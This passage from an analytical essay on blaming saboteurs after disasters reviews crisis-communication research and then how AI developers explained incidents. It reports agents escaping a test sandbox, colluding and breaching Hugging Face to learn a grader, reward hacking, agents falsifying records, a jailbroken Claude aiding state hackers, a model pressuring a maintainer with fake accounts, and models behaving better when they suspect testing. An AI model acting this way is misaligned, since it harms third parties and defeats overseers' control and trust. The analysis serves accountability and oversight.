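| 2 (608 people) | Retailer known for charity | 3.68 | 4.17 | +0.32 |
| 2 | Retailer known for harsh conduct | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0 |
| 3 (503 people) | Large chocolate maker | 4.49 | 3.52 | −0.59 |
| 3 | Large chocolate maker known for charity | 3.98 | 4.63 | +0.35 |
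| 3 | Small chocolate maker | 4.14 | 4.68 | +0.32 |
| 3 | Small chocolate maker known for charity | 4.33 | 5.09 | +0.45 |
| 4 (203 people) | Juice company known for charity | 4.35 | 5.25 | +0.53 |

Blaming a supplier hurt large companies unless they were known for good works, and it could hurt sales more than reputation. In the third experiment, willingness to buy from the large chocolate maker with no charitable record averaged 4.41 after it apologized and 3.01 after it blamed the supplier, a large effect (*d* = 0.80). In the decision rule's terms, S was greater than A for this company, so blaming someone else would have hurt it more than apologizing, even with no risk of exposure.

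Small companies and charitable ones generally did better by blaming others. Baghi and Antonetti's explanation is that people feel warmly toward such companies and so more readily accept their claims of innocence. The benefit to small companies is less certain than the benefit to charitable ones, because it fell just short of statistical significance in the first experiment. Average scores also varied a good deal between samples. The large chocolate maker's apology scored 3.55 in one experiment and 4.49 in another that used the same news report, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size.

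The fourth experiment also measured how much each participant worried about food safety. Blaming the supplier raised the juice company's ethics score by an estimated 1.43 points among the less worried and 0.90 among those with average concern. Among the most worried, the estimate was 0.37, which could easily have been chance. Baghi and Antonetti conclude that concerned people reject blame shifting, but they found only that it had no detectable benefit for this group, not that it did harm.

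That result is still discouraging for an organization that has just had a fatal accident, when nearly everyone paying attention will be worried. Baghi and Antonetti expect blame shifting to work less well in severe crises, but they did not test this.

The news reports in the experiments presented the supplier or employee as the real wrongdoer, so participants were judging accusations with some truth in them. Even in the apology groups, people rated the company above the midpoint of the scale for trying to blame somebody, probably because the report had already pointed to a culprit. The experiments therefore compare companies that blame a plausible culprit more or less heavily, and provide little evidence about companies that invent a culprit, such as a saboteur.

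### Apologizing as the victim of a hacker

A cyberattack usually involves a real criminal, though the organization may also have failed to protect itself. Antonetti and Baghi (2024), in *Responding to Cyberattacks*, ran five experiments comparing three responses: accepting responsibility, rejecting it, and apologizing while saying that the organization was also a victim. The third response did best.

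*Shifting the Blame*, a trade magazine article (Muncaster, 2024), reports that participants in four of the studies judged invented attacks. In the other study, executives commented on a potential attack on their own organization and compared the responses directly. Its result is therefore somewhat more useful to managers, but executives are probably more sympathetic to a hacked company than its customers are.

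Claiming to be a victim worked only if the organization gave evidence of the harm it had suffered and nobody could reasonably hold it partly responsible for the attack. The claim was also more persuasive when the organization seemed virtuous and the hacker highly competent. In *Communication after a cyber-attack*, an article for security professionals, Antonetti and Baghi write that organizations can therefore benefit from persuading audiences that their attackers have "significant technical skills". This is sound advice for a company that did face a skilled attacker, but it also gives other companies a reason to call a routine break-in sophisticated.

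Security practitioners doubted that many victims would meet these conditions. James Scobey, security chief at Keeper Security, told Muncaster that even a malicious attack succeeds only if some control fails, which implies some responsibility. He added that companies usually have to report a breach before they know who did it. Adam Marrè of Arctic Wolf pointed out that there is no accepted standard of reasonable computer security. He said people sympathize with a burgled shop that had locks and an alarm, but blame a hacked company however much it has spent on protection.

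Their objections fit what happened after the Australian census failed. The attacks were real, but the Australian Bureau of Statistics and IBM had not tested their defenses properly. An apology that presented them as victims would therefore have failed one of Antonetti and Baghi's conditions as soon as the reviews appeared.

#### Targeted attacks and mass thefts

Whom people blame for a data breach also depends on whom the thieves targeted. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Individuality*, Miller and Angelis surveyed 400 people about thefts that targeted either a few named individuals or a large customer database. When the thieves targeted a few individuals, respondents blamed the business less and the victims more, perhaps assuming that the victims had chosen weak passwords or clicked on a bad link.

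Blaming a business less did not make people more willing to return to it. University of Lynchburg's *Who gets blamed in data breaches?* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that people were less willing to return after a targeted theft, even after the researchers accounted for their attitudes. Blaming the affected customers did not reliably make respondents more willing to return. Some cynically thought that the thieves had not been clever and the victims had been foolish, which made them less willing to return. An organization that judges whether blaming saboteurs works only by how much blame it receives will therefore underestimate the harm done when people believe it was attacked.

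#### Evidence from real breaches

*A Framework for Effective Corporate Communication after Cyber Security Incidents* (Knight and Nurse, 2020) reviewed 45 journal articles and what security commentators had written about 14 British data breaches. Of the 14 companies, only Ticketmaster tried to blame a supplier, accusing it in 2018 of providing insecure software. The supplier replied publicly that it would have advised against putting the software on a payments page, which Ticketmaster had done without telling it. It added that no other customer had suffered a breach.

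The participants in Antonetti and Baghi's experiments never heard from the accused supplier. Outside the laboratory, the accused can often respond and may have better evidence than the accuser.

Knight and Nurse conclude that companies generally do better to take responsibility, even allowing for the risk of lawsuits. Their case studies rest on the opinions of security specialists, who know more about computer defenses than most customers and may judge weak defenses more harshly. They also discuss the telecommunications company TalkTalk, whose chief executive said after a 2015 breach that she was a victim herself. The British data regulator found serious weaknesses in TalkTalk's security and fined it £400,000.

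### Does it help to name a foreign state?

None of these experiments compares a foreign government with an ordinary criminal as the culprit while keeping the breach the same. Graves, Acquisti and Anderson (2014) came closer than most. They varied the attacker's motive in stories about stolen data and asked participants, among other things, how clever the attacker seemed, but the attackers were a student, an activist and someone seeking profit.

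*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports two survey experiments on whether Americans believe claims that a foreign state carried out a cyberattack. The experiments tested how endorsements by political parties, intelligence agencies and independent groups affect confidence in those claims. Opinion was polarized, particularly about the threat from Russia, so a company that blames a state may persuade only some customers, depending on their politics. The experiments measured confidence in the accusation and support for retaliation, so they don't show whether people excused the victim.

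Practitioners disagree about whether blaming others works, and their evidence is mostly experience. Michael Lipinski, the security chief at Securonix, said in The Outline's article *Hacked American businesses are using China as a scapegoat* that blaming a state had almost become an acceptable excuse. He summarized the reasoning as "It was a state actor, nothing we could do about it", but said he didn't accept it. The excuse is appealing because few people expect a health insurer to defeat an intelligence agency.

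Mike Egan, a lawyer at Cooley who advises hacked companies, thinks some of his clients overrate this excuse. He was listed as a speaker on a March 24, 2026, RSA Conference panel about the dangers of publicly naming an attacker (Cooley, 2026). He said some clients had a "misconception" that naming a government helps by showing that nobody could have stopped the attack (Channel Dive, 2026). Customers who had thought of it as an ordinary breach may start to ask what North Korea will do with their data. The matter then seems bigger, he said, and "that story sticks around longer".

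Another panelist, Brett Callow, who advises victims of cyberattacks at FTI Consulting, called naming an attacker "extremely risky" because a state may retaliate diplomatically and a criminal gang may leak the stolen data. Egan added that a listed company's announcements are regulated, so it may have to issue a formal correction if it changes its mind. If the press names the attacker first, Egan would usually say nothing, but Callow warned that somebody else would then speak instead.

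Both views could be right, since one is mainly about blame and the other is about fear and publicity. Naming a state might make customers less angry with the company but more worried about what happens next. Baghi and Antonetti found that shifting blame did little to help a company among worried people, which partly supports Egan. But the finding that victims are more persuasive when their attacker is competent suggests that naming a powerful state could help. An experiment could test which effect is larger by measuring over several weeks how much people blame the company and how worried they are.

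Kochman (2019), in *Rise Of Nation-State Hacks Doesn't Give Cos. A Free Pass*, reports that attorneys who sue companies and attorneys who defend them both think the attacker's identity probably won't affect a company's liability if its defenses were poor.

In 2015, the health insurer Anthem disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 78.8 million people. According to The Outline, two consulting firms that examined the breach concluded with "medium confidence" that a foreign government was behind it, but did not publicly say which. Anthem later agreed to pay $115 million to settle lawsuits and $16 million to a federal regulator. Nobody knows what Anthem would have paid if the hackers had been ordinary criminals, so the payments don't show that the finding was useless.

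### Annual reports and share prices

In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens examined how 14 companies explained bad results in their annual reports over 21 years. Companies that blamed something within their control, such as a poor management decision, tended to have higher share prices a year later than those that blamed outside causes. In a separate experiment, readers also thought better of a fictional company that took responsibility for its poor performance.

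They reason that a company which admits its mistakes appears to be in control and able to correct them. Investors may prefer that to a company that seems unable to control what happens to it. Blaming sabotage therefore has a disadvantage, because it implies that outsiders can stop the business whenever they like.

The explanations may not have caused the later gains in share price. Managers who already expect a recovery may find it easier to admit a mistake, and good managers may be both more candid and better at raising profits. The experiment avoids this problem but uses an invented company.

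Admitting fault also carries more legal risk after a disaster than after ordinary bad results. A company that admits to a failed product in its annual report invites few lawsuits, but a chemical company that admits to neglecting a pipe that killed four workers gives their families' lawyers valuable evidence. In annual reports, companies also mostly blame outside causes that investors can check, such as recessions and high prices. The study is therefore good evidence against routine excuses to shareholders but weak evidence about accusations of sabotage.

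### Governments that blame outsiders

In *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News* (2019), Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal analyzed daily news reports from Russia's largest state-owned television network. The network did not hide bad economic news, but it systematically blamed it on outside causes and credited good news to Russian politicians. It did this more around elections and protests.

Rozenas and Stukalov explain that people can see prices and their own wages, so censoring economic facts would not fool them. This fits Hood's account of how officials respond to harm that nobody can deny. The timing of the reports suggests the broadcasters, or the officials supervising them, thought the method worked. But the reports can't show whether viewers believed them.

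The Turkish government had often blamed foreign powers for the country's economic crisis. In a survey experiment in Turkey, published in 2021, Selim Erdem Aytaç compared how citizens responded to such messages and to messages that changed the subject. Blaming foreigners did little to raise support for the government, while changing the subject worked better.

The experiment is limited because Turks had already heard the accusation many times. Those it could persuade may have accepted it before the survey began, so one more message would have little effect even if the whole campaign had succeeded. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an accusation works just because governments keep making it. Officials may keep blaming foreigners because they have no better explanation, or because the message pleases their superiors.

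### After a claim is exposed

Hardly any of this research measures the cover-up penalty, which is what an organization loses when people stop believing its account. In a typical experiment, people read a statement, answer questions a few minutes later and never learn whether the statement was true, so the results can only estimate what the organization gains while people believe it. By contrast, the FCC took fifteen months to correct its account, and Union Carbide's has been in dispute for four decades.

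Reactions can also fade. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, researchers surveyed 380 people, including some of those affected. These users at first reacted slightly more strongly than the others on measures such as trust and willingness to keep using Facebook, but the differences disappeared within six months. Managers who know that anger fades may see less reason to risk a false explanation, but they may also expect people to have lost interest by the time anyone exposes one.

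*Restoring reputation with direct mail* (2001) used a more realistic setting, though it did not test exposure either. People read a letter from an international hotel chain about two recent fires. One version discussed who had caused the fires, and the other discussed how they could have happened. Men and women responded differently to the two versions, so neither was simply better. The owner of the chemical plant faces a similar choice between talking about the intruder and talking about the pipe.

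The people in most of these studies are also bystanders. Baghi and Antonetti chose to study people whom the crisis had not affected, because companies care about the opinions of potential customers. An injured worker, a judge or a safety regulator has more reason to look for contrary evidence and more power to act on it, so all three could reject a claim that potential customers believe.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much trust an organization loses when its false accusation is exposed. They could tell participants about an explosion, with the owner admitting bad maintenance to one group, firmly blaming an intruder to another, and telling a third that it "cannot rule out sabotage". A month later, they would show everyone an inspector's report finding that a corroded pipe had burst and that the owner had known. The difference in trust between the first two groups would give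 a first estimate of the reputational part of the penalty for a false accusation. Trust in the third group would show how much of that penalty an organization can avoid by hedging.

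## How AI developers have explained their own failures so far

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was in much the same position as the owner of the chemical plant. Another company had reported a break-in by an unknown attacker, and OpenAI then discovered that its own AI models had done it. It admitted this publicly the next day. Other developers have blamed internet users, an employee, unnamed attackers or the Chinese state when their systems failed or did harm. Outside evidence supports some of those claims much better than others.

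### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into part of its systems. It had recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and told law enforcement. The company did not know which AI model the agents were using, but supposed that somebody had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely available one without restrictions.

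Neither guess was right. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped their isolated test environment, shared what they learned with each other, and broke into Hugging Face's servers while trying to pass the test.

The breach looked exactly like an attack to Hugging Face, but no person had planned it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By Jore's test of malice, it was a safety failure at OpenAI that looked like a security failure to Hugging Face.

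The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security monitor raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 and 5 | Agents overload an internal server; responders find evidence of an administrator-level takeover and shut the server down |
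| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making fixes |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
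| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that did most of it |

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem in May, June and early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it on June 27. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and said that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

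### Why a false story would have been risky

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

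If that is right, OpenAI never had time to consider a cover story in private, because Hugging Face learned of the connection at about the same time. If OpenAI had blamed foreign hackers, it would have had to explain why an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's records. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted it, so federal investigators could have asked the same question. Some of OpenAI's own people were also talking to Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the company's investigation and four who knew how it tested models.

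Exposure was almost certain, so under the decision rule an organization that cared only about its own interests would have confessed. OpenAI's admission is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it alone held the records. OpenAI deserves some credit for contacting Hugging Face about the credentials before it knew what they would show. That was a normal precaution, but a company that wanted above all to avoid blame might have waited for its lawyers.

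OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for most of the ten days it took to tell Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, counts from July 11, when the break-in began, so its headline could suggest that OpenAI knew from the start. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI staff first found clues to the escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19, which agrees with the company's own account. If so, the ten days would reflect how badly OpenAI was watching its models rather than how long it kept a secret. Only internal messages could confirm what each manager knew and when.

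### What the first statement left out

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) accurately reported the main fact, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It also said it had deliberately turned off safeguards for the test. Other parts of the statement were incomplete. OpenAI said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the alert on July 19. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert, and OpenAI needed its help to connect the two events.

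The statement also didn't mention the warnings in May, June and early July, so readers could easily have thought the escape was the first sign of trouble. The people who wrote it may not have known about all the warnings, since the investigation was only two days old. OpenAI staff described the earlier activity at a security conference on August 5, and the full sequence appeared in the technical report three weeks later.

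Meanwhile, others in the industry demanded details. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the company should share "far more", and John Schulman, one of its founders, asked for a detailed transcript, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions at a press event by saying the investigation was ongoing. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Delangue asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses.

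In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. One of those points named the software the models had used to reach the internet, which Hugging Face had not done (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Each company held evidence that the other lacked. Even OpenAI's long report in August left out the exact instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

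### Blaming a "rogue" model

A developer with no enemy to blame can blame its model. This differs from blaming saboteurs because the developer built the model and can't present it as an outsider. But it can have a similar effect, since people discussing a dangerous model may ask less about the managers who tested it. The model is also a convenient scapegoat because it can't defend itself in court or in the press.

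OpenAI's July 21 statement called the incident unprecedented and said that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to "extreme lengths". It did not use the word "rogue", which came from journalists and politicians. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran an Associated Press story under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* quotes similar wording from The Hill. The press therefore did much to spread an explanation that critics thought suited OpenAI.

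Those critics made two complaints, often together. One was that talk of a rogue model hid poor engineering. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighborhood. Chaudhry said that people would demand stronger guardrails and nobody would admire the chemical (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

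Critics also complained that OpenAI had turned an apology into an advertisement. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the company's description of its failure made its models sound extraordinarily powerful, shortly before it was due to go public. OpenAI had also brought Hugging Face, which its models had attacked, into a program that gives defenders access to them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said the company could present its models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable" when it had neglected the basics (AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*). Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because both companies came out of it looking good (Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

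Klonick did not claim that OpenAI had staged the break-in, and there is no evidence that it did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the idea of a stunt ridiculous, and doubts that good publicity could outweigh the harm to a company of having a model it cannot control. The column discloses that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. A company seeking publicity would also hardly have wanted new regulation, and the day after OpenAI's statement, two members of Congress proposed a law that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

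OpenAI's technical report supports the complaint about engineering. Many test runs shared login credentials for an internal server. Staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding that somebody or something had taken over the server. Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security firm, had suspected a control failure before any of this was public.

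The same report shows that the models' ability also mattered. They found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, so Klonick's claim that someone had left the door open is too simple. One agent's written reasoning, which OpenAI published, described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and the agents went ahead anyway, so Cools also went too far in saying that the AI had followed specific instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that nobody had previously seen a language model act so independently in a cyberattack.

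Platformer argues that a developer can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. This seems right. The word "rogue" is misleading because it suggests that a model has abandoned what its maker taught it, whereas OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one case, a model that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the test system, copied the original and received a high score. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such rewards can reinforce the behavior.

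Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had given persistent models problems with no known solution and plenty of time to work on them. Calling this a loss of control is accurate if the account includes the decisions that led to it.

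Nobody has measured whether blaming a powerful model reduces the public's anger. Antonetti and Baghi found that hacked organizations are more persuasive when their attacker seems highly skilled, and a developer might likewise be more persuasive when its model seems frighteningly capable. But customers who believe a model cannot be controlled may decide not to buy it.

### How independent was the outside investigation?

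OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done. Three researchers worked at its offices for six days in all. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, had earlier posted a 13-point list of questions for the company. Their findings appeared on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

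They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. The company had said in July that the models were looking for answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the effort gained them nothing.

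The correction did not make OpenAI look noticeably better or worse, so the first version was probably an honest mistake. OpenAI had published that version within a day of learning that its models were responsible, before anyone had read most of the agents' messages.

METR and Redwood did not run the failed system, but OpenAI had considerable influence over their work:

- It chose the dates and agreed the questions. The quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation were out of scope.
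- It could remove any information that was not already public, although METR states that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without the report saying so.
- It paid no fee, but supplied about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis.

The researchers also admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent.

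The records were so long that the researchers had to use AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed it making mistakes and describing other agents' deceptions too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but said they could not rule that out. About 7 percent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, though the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious.

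The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but almost none of what OpenAI's managers knew. By comparison, Sandia answered to Congress's auditors when it examined the Iowa explosion, and the FCC's inspector general could read officials' emails. State law enforcement may find out more about OpenAI. In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the incident (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama's sent a subpoena later that month. California had served one by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year before, served its own by the start of November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

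### Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek

Other developers have blamed people, with varying amounts of evidence. On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from them. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a weakness in Tay.

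There was evidence for this, since users of the online forum 4chan had openly encouraged each other to provoke the chatbot. Many of the worst posts were text that users had typed and asked Tay to repeat. But the users had only talked to a product that Microsoft had invited the public to talk to, and Tay produced some of its offensive replies without being told what to say. Lee partly accepted this, writing that Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the problem.

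Elon Musk's company xAI has blamed its own staff. In February 2025, users noticed that its chatbot Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The company said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, but did not publicly name the person or explain the motive.

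The sudden appearance of one topic in thousands of unrelated conversations suggests that somebody had changed Grok's instructions. Nobody outside xAI could check whether the change was unauthorized. Even if it was, xAI had let one person alter what Grok told millions of people without anyone else's approval.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler. The company apologized and blamed a faulty update, while Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. The published instructions showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. This didn't prove that the instruction had caused the posts, but it let outsiders compare xAI's explanation with a public record. They had no such record for Musk's claim in 2024 that attackers had disrupted his interview with Trump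 on X.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek blamed outsiders when it restricted new registrations on January 27, 2025, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". Its app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so a surge of legitimate traffic could have caused the same trouble, as it did at the FCC. Two Chinese security companies, NSFOCUS and XLab, reported detecting DDoS attacks on DeepSeek that month. The attacks were therefore probably real, but it is unclear how much of the disruption came from them rather than from new users.

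Two days later, the security firm Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database that included users' chats and was open to anyone on the internet without a password. DeepSeek therefore had serious security faults of its own, unrelated to the DDoS attacks, while it was presenting itself as a victim.

### When the attack was real and the safeguards failed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. By its account, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the hackers got it to do so by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

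This was both a foreign attack and a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, which were meant to stop Claude from helping with such work. Naming China did not excuse that failure, and Anthropic openly described how the hackers had deceived its model. But a developer whose product carried out the hacking could make the same excuse as some hacked companies, that nobody can be expected to stop a state.

China denied involvement. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same group and test the attribution. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, including protecting the victims' privacy and its own detection methods, but without them outsiders could not verify its claim about China.

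Anthropic's report is better evidence of a willingness to disclose than OpenAI's confession, because somebody else was less likely to have exposed the facts. Victims can often tell that someone has broken in without knowing which AI model helped. The report had some commercial value because it suggested that Claude could do skilled work. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its findings and invented login credentials, which a company would be unlikely to include in an advertisement.

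### The British test of July 2026

Government agencies that test AI systems can have failures of their own. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

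Each organization could have blamed the other, because the institute had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute describes replaying the situation to find out why the model had behaved this way. Claude attacked no less often when told that its target, the maintainer, was a real person with no connection to the test. This is evidence against the natural excuse that it took the maintainer for a fictional part of the exercise. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

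Anthropic published its own findings the same month in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not try to excuse the model or blame the incident entirely on how the institute had run the test. Critics of the word "rogue" might still find it too convenient to describe a fault in the model, but Anthropic treated the dishonesty as a defect in its own product.

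Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. Either organization would be taking a risk if it told the public that the problem was solved.

### What so few cases can show

Nobody has shown that a developer invented an attacker in any of these incidents, but we can infer little from so few cases about how often developers would do so. The cases are also not a random sample, because they became public only after a victim, a user or the developer disclosed them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Nobody knows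 how many other incidents have not become public.

AI developers may be tempted more often to keep quiet about a failure than to blame it on a saboteur. If nobody outside the company has noticed the failure, a false accusation would only draw attention to it. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. They had less to lose by admitting it once OpenAI had done so, and silence had become riskier because investigators were asking about such incidents.

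The developers' accounts were easiest to check when somebody else held part of the evidence, as Hugging Face did. Doubts about Grok and DeepSeek remain partly because xAI and DeepSeek held nearly all the evidence. This pattern fits the computer outages, but differences between the companies could explain it equally well. OpenAI and Anthropic had long warned the public that their models might become dangerous, so admitting that one had done something dangerous was consistent with those warnings.

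The stakes were also fairly low, so the developers had less reason to lie. Nobody at Hugging Face died, and the company was on friendly terms with OpenAI and did not demand that anyone go to prison. No developer in these cases had to choose between admitting that its model had killed people and plausibly blaming a foreign state.

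## The incentives facing AI developers and government agencies

Suppose an AI model that manages equipment for an electricity company cuts the power to several hospitals, and 60 patients die. The model's developer finds no sign of an intruder. It might still gain by blaming foreign hackers, depending on the four quantities in the decision rule: what it would lose by admitting a fault (A), what it would lose if people believed there had been an attack (S), the penalty for a cover-up (C) and the chance of exposure (p). Nobody has measured these for AI, but laws, contracts and insurance policies give some idea of what affects each one.

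If the law makes developers pay only for harm that was their own fault, the gap between A and S widens and lying becomes more attractive. Making them pay for the harm regardless of who triggered it narrows the gap.

### The cost of admitting a fault

In an American negligence case, a defendant can argue that a stranger's crime was the real cause of the harm. The argument usually fails if the defendant should have foreseen the crime, and AI developers know that hackers attack their systems. But a developer might persuade a jury that no company could have stopped a foreign intelligence service.

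The European Union's new Product Liability Directive leaves less room for that argument. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to Morais Leitão's *New rules on product liability* (2024). Member countries must update their own laws by the same date, and some will probably be late. In the second half of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished, and twelve others as having drafts ready.

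The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), already mentioned damage caused by both a defect and a third party's act. Under the adopted Directive, the third party's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The Directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. A developer could therefore owe the same damages for a model that misbehaved as for one that an intruder hijacked through such a weakness.

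Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. A claim also requires that the product be less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect its model to withstand a foreign government's best hackers, so it would have a reason to exaggerate an attacker's skill even when the attack was real.

#### Laws on reporting incidents

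California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must tell the state within 15 days if someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model, or because an outsider stole or altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that blamed a thief would therefore still have to file a report. But the state asks only for a "short and plain statement" of what happened and requires no evidence about the cause, and the report is exempt from public records requests.

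New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses nearly the same definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The shorter deadline gives managers less time to coordinate a story, but also less time to find out what happened. Both states let developers amend a report later. Illinois has also passed an incident-reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

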